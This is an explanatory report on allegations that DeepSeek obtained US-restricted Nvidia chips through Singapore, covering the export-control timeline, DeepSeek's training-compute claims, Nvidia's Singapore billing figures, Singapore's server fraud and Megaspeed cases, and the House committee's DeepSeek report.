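# Did DeepSeek get restricted Nvidia chips through Singapore? The allegations and the US licensing debate

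## What was DeepSeek accused of in January 2025, and which chips were restricted?

In late January 2025, US officials began looking into whether DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had obtained Nvidia chips that the United States bans sellers from shipping to China. Some were asking whether DeepSeek had bought the chips through intermediaries in Singapore. The only chip DeepSeek had named in describing its latest base model was the Nvidia H800, which it could have bought legally for part of 2023.

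The accusation combines the claims that DeepSeek had restricted chips, that the chips came through Singapore, and that somebody broke the law. Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. For instance, DeepSeek could hold smuggled chips that never passed through Singapore.

### DeepSeek and its two models

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI in its trading. According to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, High-Flyer spun DeepSeek off in May 2023 and funded it alone because outside investors had little interest in AI at the time.

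DeepSeek released V3, a large language model, in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 builds on V3 and works through a problem in steps before answering, as OpenAI's o1 did. DeepSeek also launched a free assistant, which within days became the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store.

DeepSeek said that training V3 cost under $6 million, and many investors concluded that the industry had ordered far more computing power than it would need. The sell-off wiped about $1 trillion off US technology stocks, and Nvidia's shares fell 15% in five days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Takeaways from Lutnick confirmation hearing for commerce secretary*. Officials in Washington were worried that a Chinese company had nearly matched the best American models even though the United States had spent more than two years trying to keep advanced chips out of China. This meant that DeepSeek had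 either needed surprisingly few chips or had more than it admitted.

### Which chips needed a license, and when

US export controls forbid sending certain goods or technology to certain countries or users without a government license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. It also keeps the Entity List, a list of organizations that controlled exports can't be sent to without a special license, which is usually refused. A chip is restricted if exporting it to China required a US license on the date in question, so a chip can become restricted long after its launch.

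A license requirement stops short of a ban because BIS can approve a sale. BIS refuses applications by default under a "presumption of denial" and weighs each one under "case-by-case review". Under either policy, a seller who ships without a license breaks the law.

The disputed chips are all Nvidia GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. The A100 is the oldest. The H100, H200, H800 and H20 belong to the Hopper generation, and Blackwell is the generation after that.

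The restrictions on these chips began on August 26, 2022, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China, according to Nvidia's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. General rules followed in October 2022 and covered both chips, partly through a limit on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, designed to stay under that limit of 600 gigabytes per second, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The H800 kept the H100's computing power and reduced only its network bandwidth. BIS restricted both modified chips in October 2023, according to Caixin Global's (2025) timeline of the controls. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if Nvidia redesigned a chip around a limit, "I'm going to control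 it the very next day."

Nvidia redesigned its chips again, producing the weaker H20 for the Chinese market. The H20 could be sold there without a license until April 2025, when the government told Nvidia that it also required one, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reported. Three months later, the administration said it would approve H20 licenses, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*.

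| Chip | When sellers could ship it to China without a license | License required | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until August 26, 2022 | Since August 26, 2022 | License required; case-by-case review possible since January 15, 2026 |
| H100 | Never; the requirement came while the chip was still forthcoming | Since August 26, 2022 | License required; case-by-case review possible since January 15, 2026 |
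| H800 | From its launch in 2023 until October 2023 | Since October 2023 | License required |
| H20 | From its launch, after October 2023, until April 2025 | Since April 2025 | License required |
| H200 | Never | Since its launch | License required; case-by-case review possible since January 15, 2026 |
| Blackwell chips | Never | Since their launch | License required; presumption of denial |

The January 2026 date comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under this rule, sellers still need a license but are more likely to get one, so the common description of it as legalizing the H200 is an overstatement. It covers chips up to roughly the H200's level, with a "total processing performance" (a score for arithmetic speed) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The seller must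 certify, among other things, that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and that shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The H800 and H20 fall under the performance limits, but the shipment limit is hard to meet for chips that Nvidia made specifically for China.

Few H200s reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By mid-November, Nvidia had stopped shipping AI chips to China again. Betz (2026) writes in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments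 despite US approval* that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in its latest quarter and left Chinese data center sales out of its next forecast.

The H800's row matters most for DeepSeek. The controls cover exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a country, but they don't apply retroactively to shipments that needed no license at the time. An H800 that entered China in August 2023 was therefore lawful, and DeepSeek could keep using it after the rules changed, whereas the same chip shipped without a license that December would be contraband. The relevant date is the date of export, which can be well after the date of the order. A Chinese owner who resold a lawfully imported H800 inside China after October 2023 could also violate the rules, since they cover transfers.

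In 2023 the Biden administration extended the restrictions to more than 40 countries that it feared could pass chips on to China, but not to Singapore, according to Bloomberg's *US probing if DeepSeek got Nvidia chips from firms in Singapore*. Singapore is a transshipment hub, meaning that many goods pass through it on their way elsewhere. Until the rules widened in January 2025, a company there could buy H100s without a US license. The offense would be shipping them on to China. This is called diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a user or country other than the one declared to the seller or the authorities.

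### What DeepSeek said it used

DeepSeek's own account is in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company says it trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, and it counts the work in GPU-hours, one GPU-hour being one chip running for one hour:

- pre-training, in which the model learns from 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text): 2,664,000 GPU-hours
- extending the length of text the model can handle: 119,000
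- post-training, which adjusts the model to human preferences: 5,000

The total is 2,788,000 GPU-hours, or about 1,361 hours (57 days) for each of 2,048 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, the figure that investors reacted to.

That figure covers one successful training run at an assumed rental rate. The technical report says it excludes earlier research and ablation experiments (trial runs in which researchers change or remove one component to see what it contributes). The figure also leaves out salaries and the training of R1. Patel and colleagues compare the headline number to treating one line of a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. They estimate that DeepSeek has spent well above $500 million on hardware over its history.

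DeepSeek's reported figure of 2.79 million GPU-hours for V3 seems plausible, although Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about eleven times as many, 30.84 million on H100s, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Most of the gap comes from V3's "mixture of experts" design, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on any given token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters every time, which is also about eleven times as many. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately used general formulas for training compute and predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported.

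So V3 did not need a secret cluster, but this doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used. An H100 has the same computing power as an H800, so the training run would have taken roughly as many hours on restricted H100s. The only evidence for which kind it used is DeepSeek's own word, which its researchers repeated in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), several months after the accusations.

### The estimate of 50,000 chips

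Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC he suspected that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not talk about them because of the export controls. Elon Musk replied, "Obviously." Sherwood News' *The trillion-dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* (2025) treated most such claims as speculation. It noted that smugglers had reportedly brought H100s into China, but that there was no evidence DeepSeek had done so.

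Patel and colleagues published a more careful version on January 31, 2025. They believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, but warned that this did not mean 50,000 H100s. Their breakdown included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The rest, roughly 30,000 by subtraction, would be H20s. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any restrictions existed.

The SemiAnalysis estimate is consistent with the V3 report, which gives the number of chips used for one training run. SemiAnalysis estimated all the chips that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared for trading, research, training and serving users. By those figures, training V3 would have used about 4% of the Hopper chips for eight weeks.

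The estimate comes from analysts who follow chip supply. They state it as a belief and refer readers to their firm's Accelerator Model for the detail. The H20 part is easy to accept because Nvidia had made over a million H20s in nine months, all for a market where they were legal, and 30,000 would be about 3% of that. The H100 part is harder to support in the same way because there was no open trade with China to count, yet the charge of lawbreaking depends on the H100s.

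According to the dates in the table, about 60% of the estimated fleet (the H20s) could legally be shipped to China in January 2025. Another 20% (the H800s) was legal if it shipped before the October 2023 rules took effect. The remaining 20% is H100s, which DeepSeek could never have legally imported without a license.

Even with the H100s, there is some doubt about whether anyone broke US rules. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had "access to" the chips and that the fleet was to some extent geographically spread out. Remote access means using chips in a data center abroad over a network, without importing them. US rules did not generally require a license for it until November 2026, when BIS introduced the controls described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). DeepSeek may have broken no rule if it rented H100s from a foreign owner.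 If the chips were in Hangzhou, someone almost certainly broke the rules, though that could be a reseller rather than DeepSeek.

### What officials and their sources said

Howard Lutnick made the accusation publicly before the press reported any investigation. At his Senate confirmation hearing for commerce secretary on January 29, 2025, he spoke of Nvidia's chips, "which they bought tons of, and they found their ways around it," according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn't 'Above Board'* (2025). He also called it "nonsense" to think that DeepSeek had done everything above board. In the remarks the press quoted, he did not name a type of chip, a quantity or a country of transit. He was not yet in charge of enforcement, and his testimony is better read as suspicion than as a finding.

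The next evening, Washington time, Bloomberg reported that White House and FBI officials were trying to determine whether DeepSeek had used intermediaries in Singapore to buy banned Nvidia chips. The story cited anonymous sources familiar with the matter. The FBI declined to comment. Nvidia had indicated earlier that week that it believed DeepSeek had not violated the restrictions.

On January 31, Reuters reported a narrower claim involving a different agency. Its only source, an unnamed person, said that the Commerce Department was looking into whether DeepSeek had used chips that sellers may not ship to China. The same person said that investigators had tracked organized chip smuggling to China from countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The Star ran the report under the headline *US probing whether DeepSeek got Nvidia AI chips through Singapore, other countries*,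 which connects the smuggling to DeepSeek, but the source, as quoted by Reuters, was describing smuggling in general and did not make that connection. Reuters could not determine whether DeepSeek had used any controlled chips besides the H800s.

The most specific allegation about Singapore in either story was that officials were asking whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through the country. Nobody in either story said that the officials had found out.

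Some of the anger in Congress was about the export rules rather than smuggling. The leaders of the House Select Committee on China, the Republican John Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to the national security adviser on January 29. They asked for strict licensing of exports to countries like Singapore, but also complained that DeepSeek had made extensive use of the H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall outside the controls. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley made a similar complaint in a February letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, in which they blamed the Commerce Department for closing the H800 loophole too late. In doing so, they more or less conceded that DeepSeek could have bought those chips legally.

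The Commerce Department does not appear to have announced any result of its inquiry, almost two years on. The inquiry may have stalled. On December 3, 2026, CBS News reported that dozens of Commerce investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China had nearly stopped in 2025. Investigators grew so frustrated with interference from Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, and others that they began passing cases to the FBI. "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said, in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). The quoted passages describe the caseload as a whole and do not mention DeepSeek, so they don't show whether its case was among those that stalled. But if the department was letting such cases lapse, the lack of an announced result is very weak evidence about whether DeepSeek had the chips.

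## Did Nvidia's Singapore sales reveal a route to China?

Nvidia's Singapore sales did not reveal a route to China. Nvidia billed about 22% of its revenue to Singapore in the quarter that critics cited, but it delivered hardly any of those goods there, and the figure doesn't show where they went instead. Prosecutors and reporters have since found better reasons to suspect that Singapore companies helped move Nvidia chips to China. Those reasons come from criminal charges and import records, none of which name DeepSeek as the buyer.

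### What the 22% figure counts

The suspicion started with Nvidia's accounts. *Segment Information*, a note in its filing for the quarter that ended on October 27, 2024, lists $7.7 billion of revenue for Singapore out of a total of $35.1 billion. Only the United States had more, and China had $5.4 billion. Critics reasoned that a city-state of about six million people couldn't be using that many chips, so somebody had to be sending them on, probably to China.

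The trend also looked suspicious. Revenue billed to Singapore rose tenfold, from $2.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $23.7 billion two years later, according to Nvidia's annual report. The company's total revenue grew less than fivefold over the same period. The US restrictions on the A100 and H100 began during the first of those fiscal years.

Nvidia says it sorted revenue by billing location, meaning the country of the office that receives the invoice. If an American cloud company has its Singapore subsidiary pay for chips that go to a data center in Texas, the sale counts as Singapore revenue. Nvidia had already said in its October 2024 filing, before the DeepSeek story, that most shipments behind the Singapore figure went elsewhere and that shipments to Singapore itself were "insignificant". It repeated this explanation in April 2025, when the House Select Committee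 raised the issue again, and added that the billing addresses often belonged to subsidiaries of US customers and that the products went to places like the United States and Taiwan, not to China.

Nvidia's annual report shows that it billed $23,684 million to Singapore in the year to January 26, 2025, or 18% of its total revenue of $130,497 million. The report puts shipments to Singapore at less than 2% of total revenue, which is less than $2,610 million. So at least $21,074 million, or 89% of what Nvidia billed to Singapore, was for goods it delivered somewhere else.

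Singapore's government reached a similar result. Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament on February 18, 2025 that physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025). He said large companies and the government were using most of those chips in Singapore. Answering follow-up questions, he tied the figure to the same quarter as the 22%, according to the ministry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025). Deliveries to Singapore that quarter were therefore worth less than $351 million, or under five cents for every dollar Nvidia billed there.

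### What the billing explanation leaves open

Nvidia's Singapore revenue alone therefore doesn't show that chips reached China. But the evidence covers only the invoice and the first delivery, and a customer can resell a server after receiving it.

*Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) explains that Nvidia relies on companies such as Dell and Super Micro to build servers around its chips, and that these companies sell the servers either directly or through intermediaries. If a Singapore reseller bought such a server and shipped it to China, Nvidia's accounts would show only its own sale to the server maker, listed under the country of the server maker's billing office. A smuggling route through Singapore could therefore exist without adding to Nvidia's Singapore revenue, so the 22% figure is weak evidence either for or against one.

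Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, later told investors in Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that Singapore again accounted for 22% of billed revenue, and that over 99% of the data center computing revenue billed there was for US-based customers. Nvidia's filing for that quarter applies the 99% figure only to "controlled" products, meaning those in particular export control categories, over the six months to July 27, 2025.

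This figure at least concerns advanced chips and who ordered them. However, the period it covers starts after DeepSeek had released both V3 and R1. Dell and Super Micro are also US-based customers, and the filing doesn't make clear whether "customer" means the company that placed the order with Nvidia or the one that ended up with the server. If it means the company that placed the order, a server that Dell sold to a dishonest reseller would count toward the 99%.

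A small percentage of Nvidia's revenue is also a lot of hardware. The company took in $46.7 billion that quarter, so 22% is about $10.3 billion, and 1% of that $10.3 billion is about $100 million. Malaysian import records imply a price of roughly $45,000 per chip for Nvidia's newer GB300. At that price, $100 million would buy about 2,200 chips, slightly more than the 2,048 DeepSeek said it used to train V3. These figures are not evidence that DeepSeek got any of these chips, but they are too coarse to rule it out.

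Nvidia no longer publishes a Singapore figure. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026 it began sorting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, which it says gives a better picture, and it recalculated earlier years to match. The fiscal 2026 version of Nvidia's *Segment Information* can be set against the original figures for the year to January 2025:

| Country | By billing location | By customer headquarters |
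|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | No separate figure |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

The biggest increase is in the United States, which fits Nvidia's explanation. But China's figure also rises, by $7.9 billion, or 46%. So, on balance, Chinese companies were buying billions of dollars of Nvidia products through offices outside China. Some of those offices were probably in Singapore, though the filing doesn't include a count.

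That slightly weakens the claim that Singapore billing reflects sales to Western customers, but it doesn't show smuggling. The totals include gaming cards and the H20, which Nvidia could still sell to China without a license that year. A company's headquarters, like its billing address, also doesn't show where the goods went.

### Singapore's response

Singapore first responded officially on February 1, 2025, two days after the press reported the US inquiry. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Press Statement on Whether DeepSeek Gained Access to US Export-Controlled Chips* (2025) repeats the 22% figure and Nvidia's billing explanation, and adds that Singapore expects US companies to comply with US export controls. It says Nvidia "has also stated that there is no reason to believe" that DeepSeek obtained controlled products from Singapore. The ministry was passing on Nvidia's view, and the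 statement doesn't mention any check of its own.

In Parliament, opposition member Jamus Lim accepted that companies were booking revenue in Singapore legitimately, but argued that the imbalance in the headline figures still invited a reaction. He asked whether the foreign ministry had been aware of it. Foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan replied that such figures were not unusual for a trading hub, and that the real issue was whether companies were using Singapore to evade other countries' controls.

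Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce the US chip rules, which are unilateral. Its Strategic Goods (Control) Act gives effect to export controls agreed on by groups of countries. Its ministers say they won't tolerate companies that use deception to get around unilateral rules, and that Singapore Customs helps foreign investigators as far as local law permits. A reseller who shipped H100s from Singapore to China could break US law without breaking Singapore's, unless the reseller also lied to somebody. Singapore has therefore treated its main chip case as fraud.

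### The server fraud case

On February 27, 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud by false representation, accusing them of misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment. K. Shanmugam, the law minister, said four days later that the servers came from Dell and Super Micro and had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. In March, prosecutors told the court that the case involved about US$390 million.

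Shanmugam said that the servers "may contain Nvidia chips" and that investigators weren't certain whether Malaysia was the final destination, Gao and Hawkins report. He had asked both Malaysia and the United States for information. He said the inquiry had started with an anonymous tip rather than a foreign request. He did not link the case to DeepSeek or any other Chinese buyer, because the investigation was still going on.

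The case has since grown. Prosecutors charged four companies on July 1, 2026, and the authorities have seized S$56 million in assets, according to Chua (2026) in *Nvidia chips case*. On July 6, prosecutors brought nine more charges against one of the original defendants, Alan Wei Zhaolun, for a total of 11. They allege that he spent more than S$38 million in criminal proceeds on a house, Alkhatib (2026) reports in *Nvidia chips case*. Wei, an executive at Aperia Group, pleaded not guilty, according to Hess (2026) in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*.

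A fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, received 41 charges on November 13, 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) connects the charges to the purchase of 917 servers, and CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) describes Shi as a key officer of two companies that allegedly committed the offenses. If each server held eight GPUs, a common design, the 917 servers would contain about 7,300 chips. That many chips would matter to an AI developer, though their sale would be far too small to notice in Nvidia's revenue.

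These are still allegations, and the reports up to mid-November describe no convictions. Hess writes that the defendants allegedly rerouted the servers to China, which goes further than Shanmugam did in 2025. A verdict might not establish who the real end user was, because fraud of this kind depends on what the buyers told the suppliers. Prosecutors could win by proving only that the declared end user was false.

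Neither the reported charges nor Shanmugam's account names DeepSeek as the recipient.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud computing company, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, ostensibly for data centers in Southeast Asia. The United States is investigating allegations that it used those data centers as cover for sending chips to Chinese customers, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026).

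The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) dates the inquiry into Megaspeed to February 2025, when Singapore's police and customs opened an investigation into several companies over possible false declarations in buying servers. The ministry says no other country had asked for the investigation.

In June 2025 a US Commerce Department official and Singapore police questioned Megaspeed's chair, Alice Huang, about whether she had sent AI technology meant for Malaysia to China. Her answers didn't satisfy the police, who took her passport. This account comes from a New York Times investigation, which The Business Times published in Singapore as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* (2026).

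Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed that same month and has kept the ban in place, except for spare parts that the Commerce Department allowed. But Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, according to Malaysian trade records reported by Bloomberg and summarized in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The New York Times found shipping records for more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips over roughly eight months. The two totals probably cover many of the same shipments, so they shouldn't be added together.

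Server makers may have supplied these chips without Nvidia's approval, or Nvidia's ban may have been less complete than it sounds. Nvidia's statements are inconsistent. In November 2025, it told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told it did not. That statement is odd because Nvidia had already cut Megaspeed off. In the summer of 2026, its general counsel told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity. As of November 10, 2026, Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia cloud partner.

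There is also reason to doubt Nvidia's checks on the hardware. Nvidia said in November 2025 that everything was where it should be. Bloomberg later found that Nvidia had given US officials a count of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners that was 50,000 too low. Nvidia also told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators, two of which said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

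Diversion would mean that the chips went on from Malaysia to China, and the import records don't show that. Chinese customers could have used the chips while they stayed in Malaysia. The New York Times reports that Alibaba executives visited a Malaysian data center in late 2025 where Megaspeed engineers were working with Blackwell chips. The visit fits a rental arrangement, which US rules generally allowed at the time, at least as well as it fits smuggling. Malaysia's trade ministry is checking whether anyone re-exported the chips and says it never cleared Megaspeed or its local affiliate Speedmatrix, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, but by November 2026 it was saying it was investigating whether it had complied with export controls.

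The US Commerce Department moved on November 23, 2026 to add Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. It cited the risk that they would divert advanced computing technology to unauthorized users, Wong (2026) reports in *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. That is a lower bar than proof that they had done so.

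Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 24 that Singapore had released Alice Huang because a thorough investigation found no basis for prosecuting her. The inquiry into the company continues. Wong said Singapore doesn't have full information on where the chips ended up and had asked the United States for help, but "not all of it was forthcoming." The two governments are working on a mechanism that would let the US enforce its own controls.

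The allegations against Megaspeed concern Chinese customers in general, and The New York Times names only Alibaba. DeepSeek does not appear as a recipient in the Times account or in the reported reasons for the Entity List decision.

### The US charges over Super Micro servers

American prosecutors have brought their own case involving Super Micro. In March 2026 they charged three people tied to the company, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia. The Justice Department did not name DeepSeek as a recipient when it announced the charges.

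## What did the House report and later evidence show about DeepSeek's chips?

The April 2025 House report added no evidence of its own that DeepSeek had restricted chips. The committee took its numbers from SemiAnalysis and misdescribed a Singapore fraud case. Stronger evidence came later, and most of it concerns newer chips. In November 2026, researchers found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell hardware in DeepSeek's V4 models, so DeepSeek very likely used restricted chips for V4, though it may have rented them abroad. The evidence about V3 and R1, the models that started the dispute, is much weaker. Nobody has shown that chips for any of these models came through Singapore.

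### Where the committee got its chip claims

The House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked* on April 16, 2025. Most of the report concerns other allegations, namely that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China, censors its answers and copied American AI models.

The chip chapter is about two pages long and has 13 endnotes. Eight cite press stories, three cite SemiAnalysis, one cites the 2022 export rules and one cites Nvidia's financial filings. For other charges the committee had material of its own, such as Chinese corporate records on DeepSeek's ownership and a written statement from OpenAI about copying, but it cited nothing comparable for the chips.

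The committee wrote that DeepSeek "reportedly utilizes tens of thousands of chips that are currently restricted" and that it had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips. The total is the SemiAnalysis estimate of about 50,000 Hopper chips plus the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer bought in 2021.

The word "currently" makes the number sound worse than it is. By the end of April 2025, all four types of chip in the estimate needed a license to be shipped to China, but only the 10,000 H100s had always needed one.

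The committee also left out Patel and colleagues' point that DeepSeek shared these chips with High-Flyer and that the two companies used them for many things besides training models.

The committee's strongest claim was that there was "growing evidence of a coordinated effort" by DeepSeek and other Chinese companies to import banned chips illegally. It supported this mainly with two points about Singapore.

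The committee also cited Nvidia's revenue, noting that China's share had fallen since early 2022 while Singapore's had risen, even though shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of the total. It said this "raises questions" about diversion. But Nvidia's defense rests mainly on the same gap between billing and deliveries, which doesn't show where the goods ended up.

The committee also cited the arrests in Singapore, but it misstated the charges. It wrote that the authorities had charged three people over the "illegal export of advanced Nvidia chips to DeepSeek in China", in violation of US export controls. The charges were for fraud and did not name DeepSeek. The committee's endnote cites a Reuters story whose headline describes the charge as fraud and attributes the Nvidia link to the media.

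The committee also pointed out that the arrests came right after its leaders wrote to the White House in January about smuggling through Singapore. Singapore says its inquiry began with an anonymous tip.

Apart from its description of the arrests, the chapter contains an outside estimate, a revenue pattern with an innocent explanation, and press reports that the Commerce Department was investigating. These justified asking Nvidia questions, but they weren't evidence that DeepSeek had smuggled anything.

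### How "reportedly" became fact

The committee's Republicans and Democrats announced the report in separate releases on the same day. The Republicans' *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) and the Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) both state, in identical words, that DeepSeek "was reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips, which may have been obtained" by circumventing the controls.

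The hedges are appropriate, but "developed using" is a stretch, since SemiAnalysis was not counting the chips behind any one model.

In their releases, the Republicans wrote that DeepSeek trained its model on material unlawfully taken from American models, while the Democrats wrote that it "likely" did. Only the Republicans included an item headed "Corporate Complicity", in which they accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of ordering a modified chip to exploit loopholes after the October 2023 restrictions. According to the report, however, he ordered it in 2022, before the first general rules.

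Nine days later, the committee dropped the report's hedges in *The Select* (2025), its weekly summary for April 25. It described the report as "revealing that U.S.-made Nvidia chips were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek and said DeepSeek had acquired them "via shell companies and third-party vendors". The report's chip chapter doesn't mention shell companies. The summary also lists the A100s among the restricted chips of concern but omits that High-Flyer bought its A100s lawfully.

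No new evidence appeared in those nine days, so the summary was probably a careless paraphrase. But the committee used the firmer version again in a later report on China's dependence on Western suppliers, writing that *DeepSeek Unmasked* had "revealed" that Chinese models benefited from training on restricted Nvidia chips. That statement traces back to the SemiAnalysis estimate.

### What the committee asked Nvidia, and what it got

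Along with the report, the committee's leaders sent Nvidia a letter. They asked about customers from 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, and who was ultimately using the chips, according to Claims Journal (2025). They singled out Malaysia and Singapore and gave Nvidia until April 30 to respond.

The question about end users was useful because Nvidia's public accounts cover only the invoice and the first delivery. The threshold was less useful, because five customers buying 410 chips each could supply a cluster the size of the one DeepSeek described for V3 without any of them appearing on the list.

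Nvidia replied publicly that it follows "the government's directions to the letter", and repeated its explanation of the Singapore revenue.

Nvidia later gave the committee documents about DeepSeek, which the chairman, John Moolenaar, described in a letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on January 28, 2026. According to the House Select Committee on China (2026), the documents show that Nvidia staff helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently by fitting the algorithms, software and hardware to one another. Nvidia also proposed packaging DeepSeek's model as a ready-made product for its business customers.

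The chips in question were H800s. According to an internal Nvidia record that Moolenaar quoted, V3 needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". He argued that Nvidia had undermined the export controls by helping DeepSeek get near-frontier performance from weaker chips. He didn't accuse Nvidia of breaking the export rules, and he acknowledged that DeepSeek wasn't on any US blacklist at the time and looked like an ordinary commercial customer. Nvidia responded that China's military does not depend on American technology, according to TaiwanPlus' *Reuters* summary.

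The letter slightly supports DeepSeek on the smuggling question. Moolenaar had a strong reason to publicize any record of H100s at DeepSeek, but the record he chose to quote mentions H800s. This evidence is weak because the number of hours exactly matches the one DeepSeek had published, and Nvidia's staff may have copied it. The letter also contains no information about Nvidia's customers in Singapore or Malaysia.

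### From H100s to Blackwells

In January 2025, DeepSeek denied using any export-controlled GPUs that may have been imported illegally, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns*. It has mostly not responded to the more specific claims that followed.

The first of these came in June 2025, when a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s. The official, who spoke anonymously, said the company had "sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls" and was also trying to use chips in the region's data centers remotely. The official declined to say whether the evasion had worked or to give details of the shell companies, according to the story, which NDTV ran as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*.

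The same Reuters story had better evidence from three other sources, who said DeepSeek did have H100s and had obtained them after the ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 Alexandr Wang had suggested. Reuters couldn't verify the number. The sources' description would fit SemiAnalysis's figure of 10,000, but it would also fit a few hundred.

Nvidia contradicted these sources: "Our review indicates that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100." It didn't say what it had reviewed. Nvidia would know about its own sales and its technical work with DeepSeek, but it might well not know about servers DeepSeek had bought from a reseller.

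In December 2025 the allegations moved on to Blackwell chips. The tech publication The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand smuggled Blackwells, citing six unnamed sources. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* sets out the alleged method:

- Shell companies bought Nvidia servers and installed them in a real data center in Southeast Asia.
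- Contractors for the server makers inspected the site and confirmed that the installation complied with the export rules.
- Smugglers then took the data center apart and carried the servers into China.

Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) does not specify the countries involved, so even the region is uncertain. Nvidia said it had seen no substantiation of "phantom datacenters" and had received no tips about them. It said such smuggling "seems far-fetched", but that it would pursue any tip. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

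Nvidia's reply is weaker than its answer about the H100s. The alleged scheme would have been designed to pass inspection, so the absence of tips is about what one would expect whether or not it existed.

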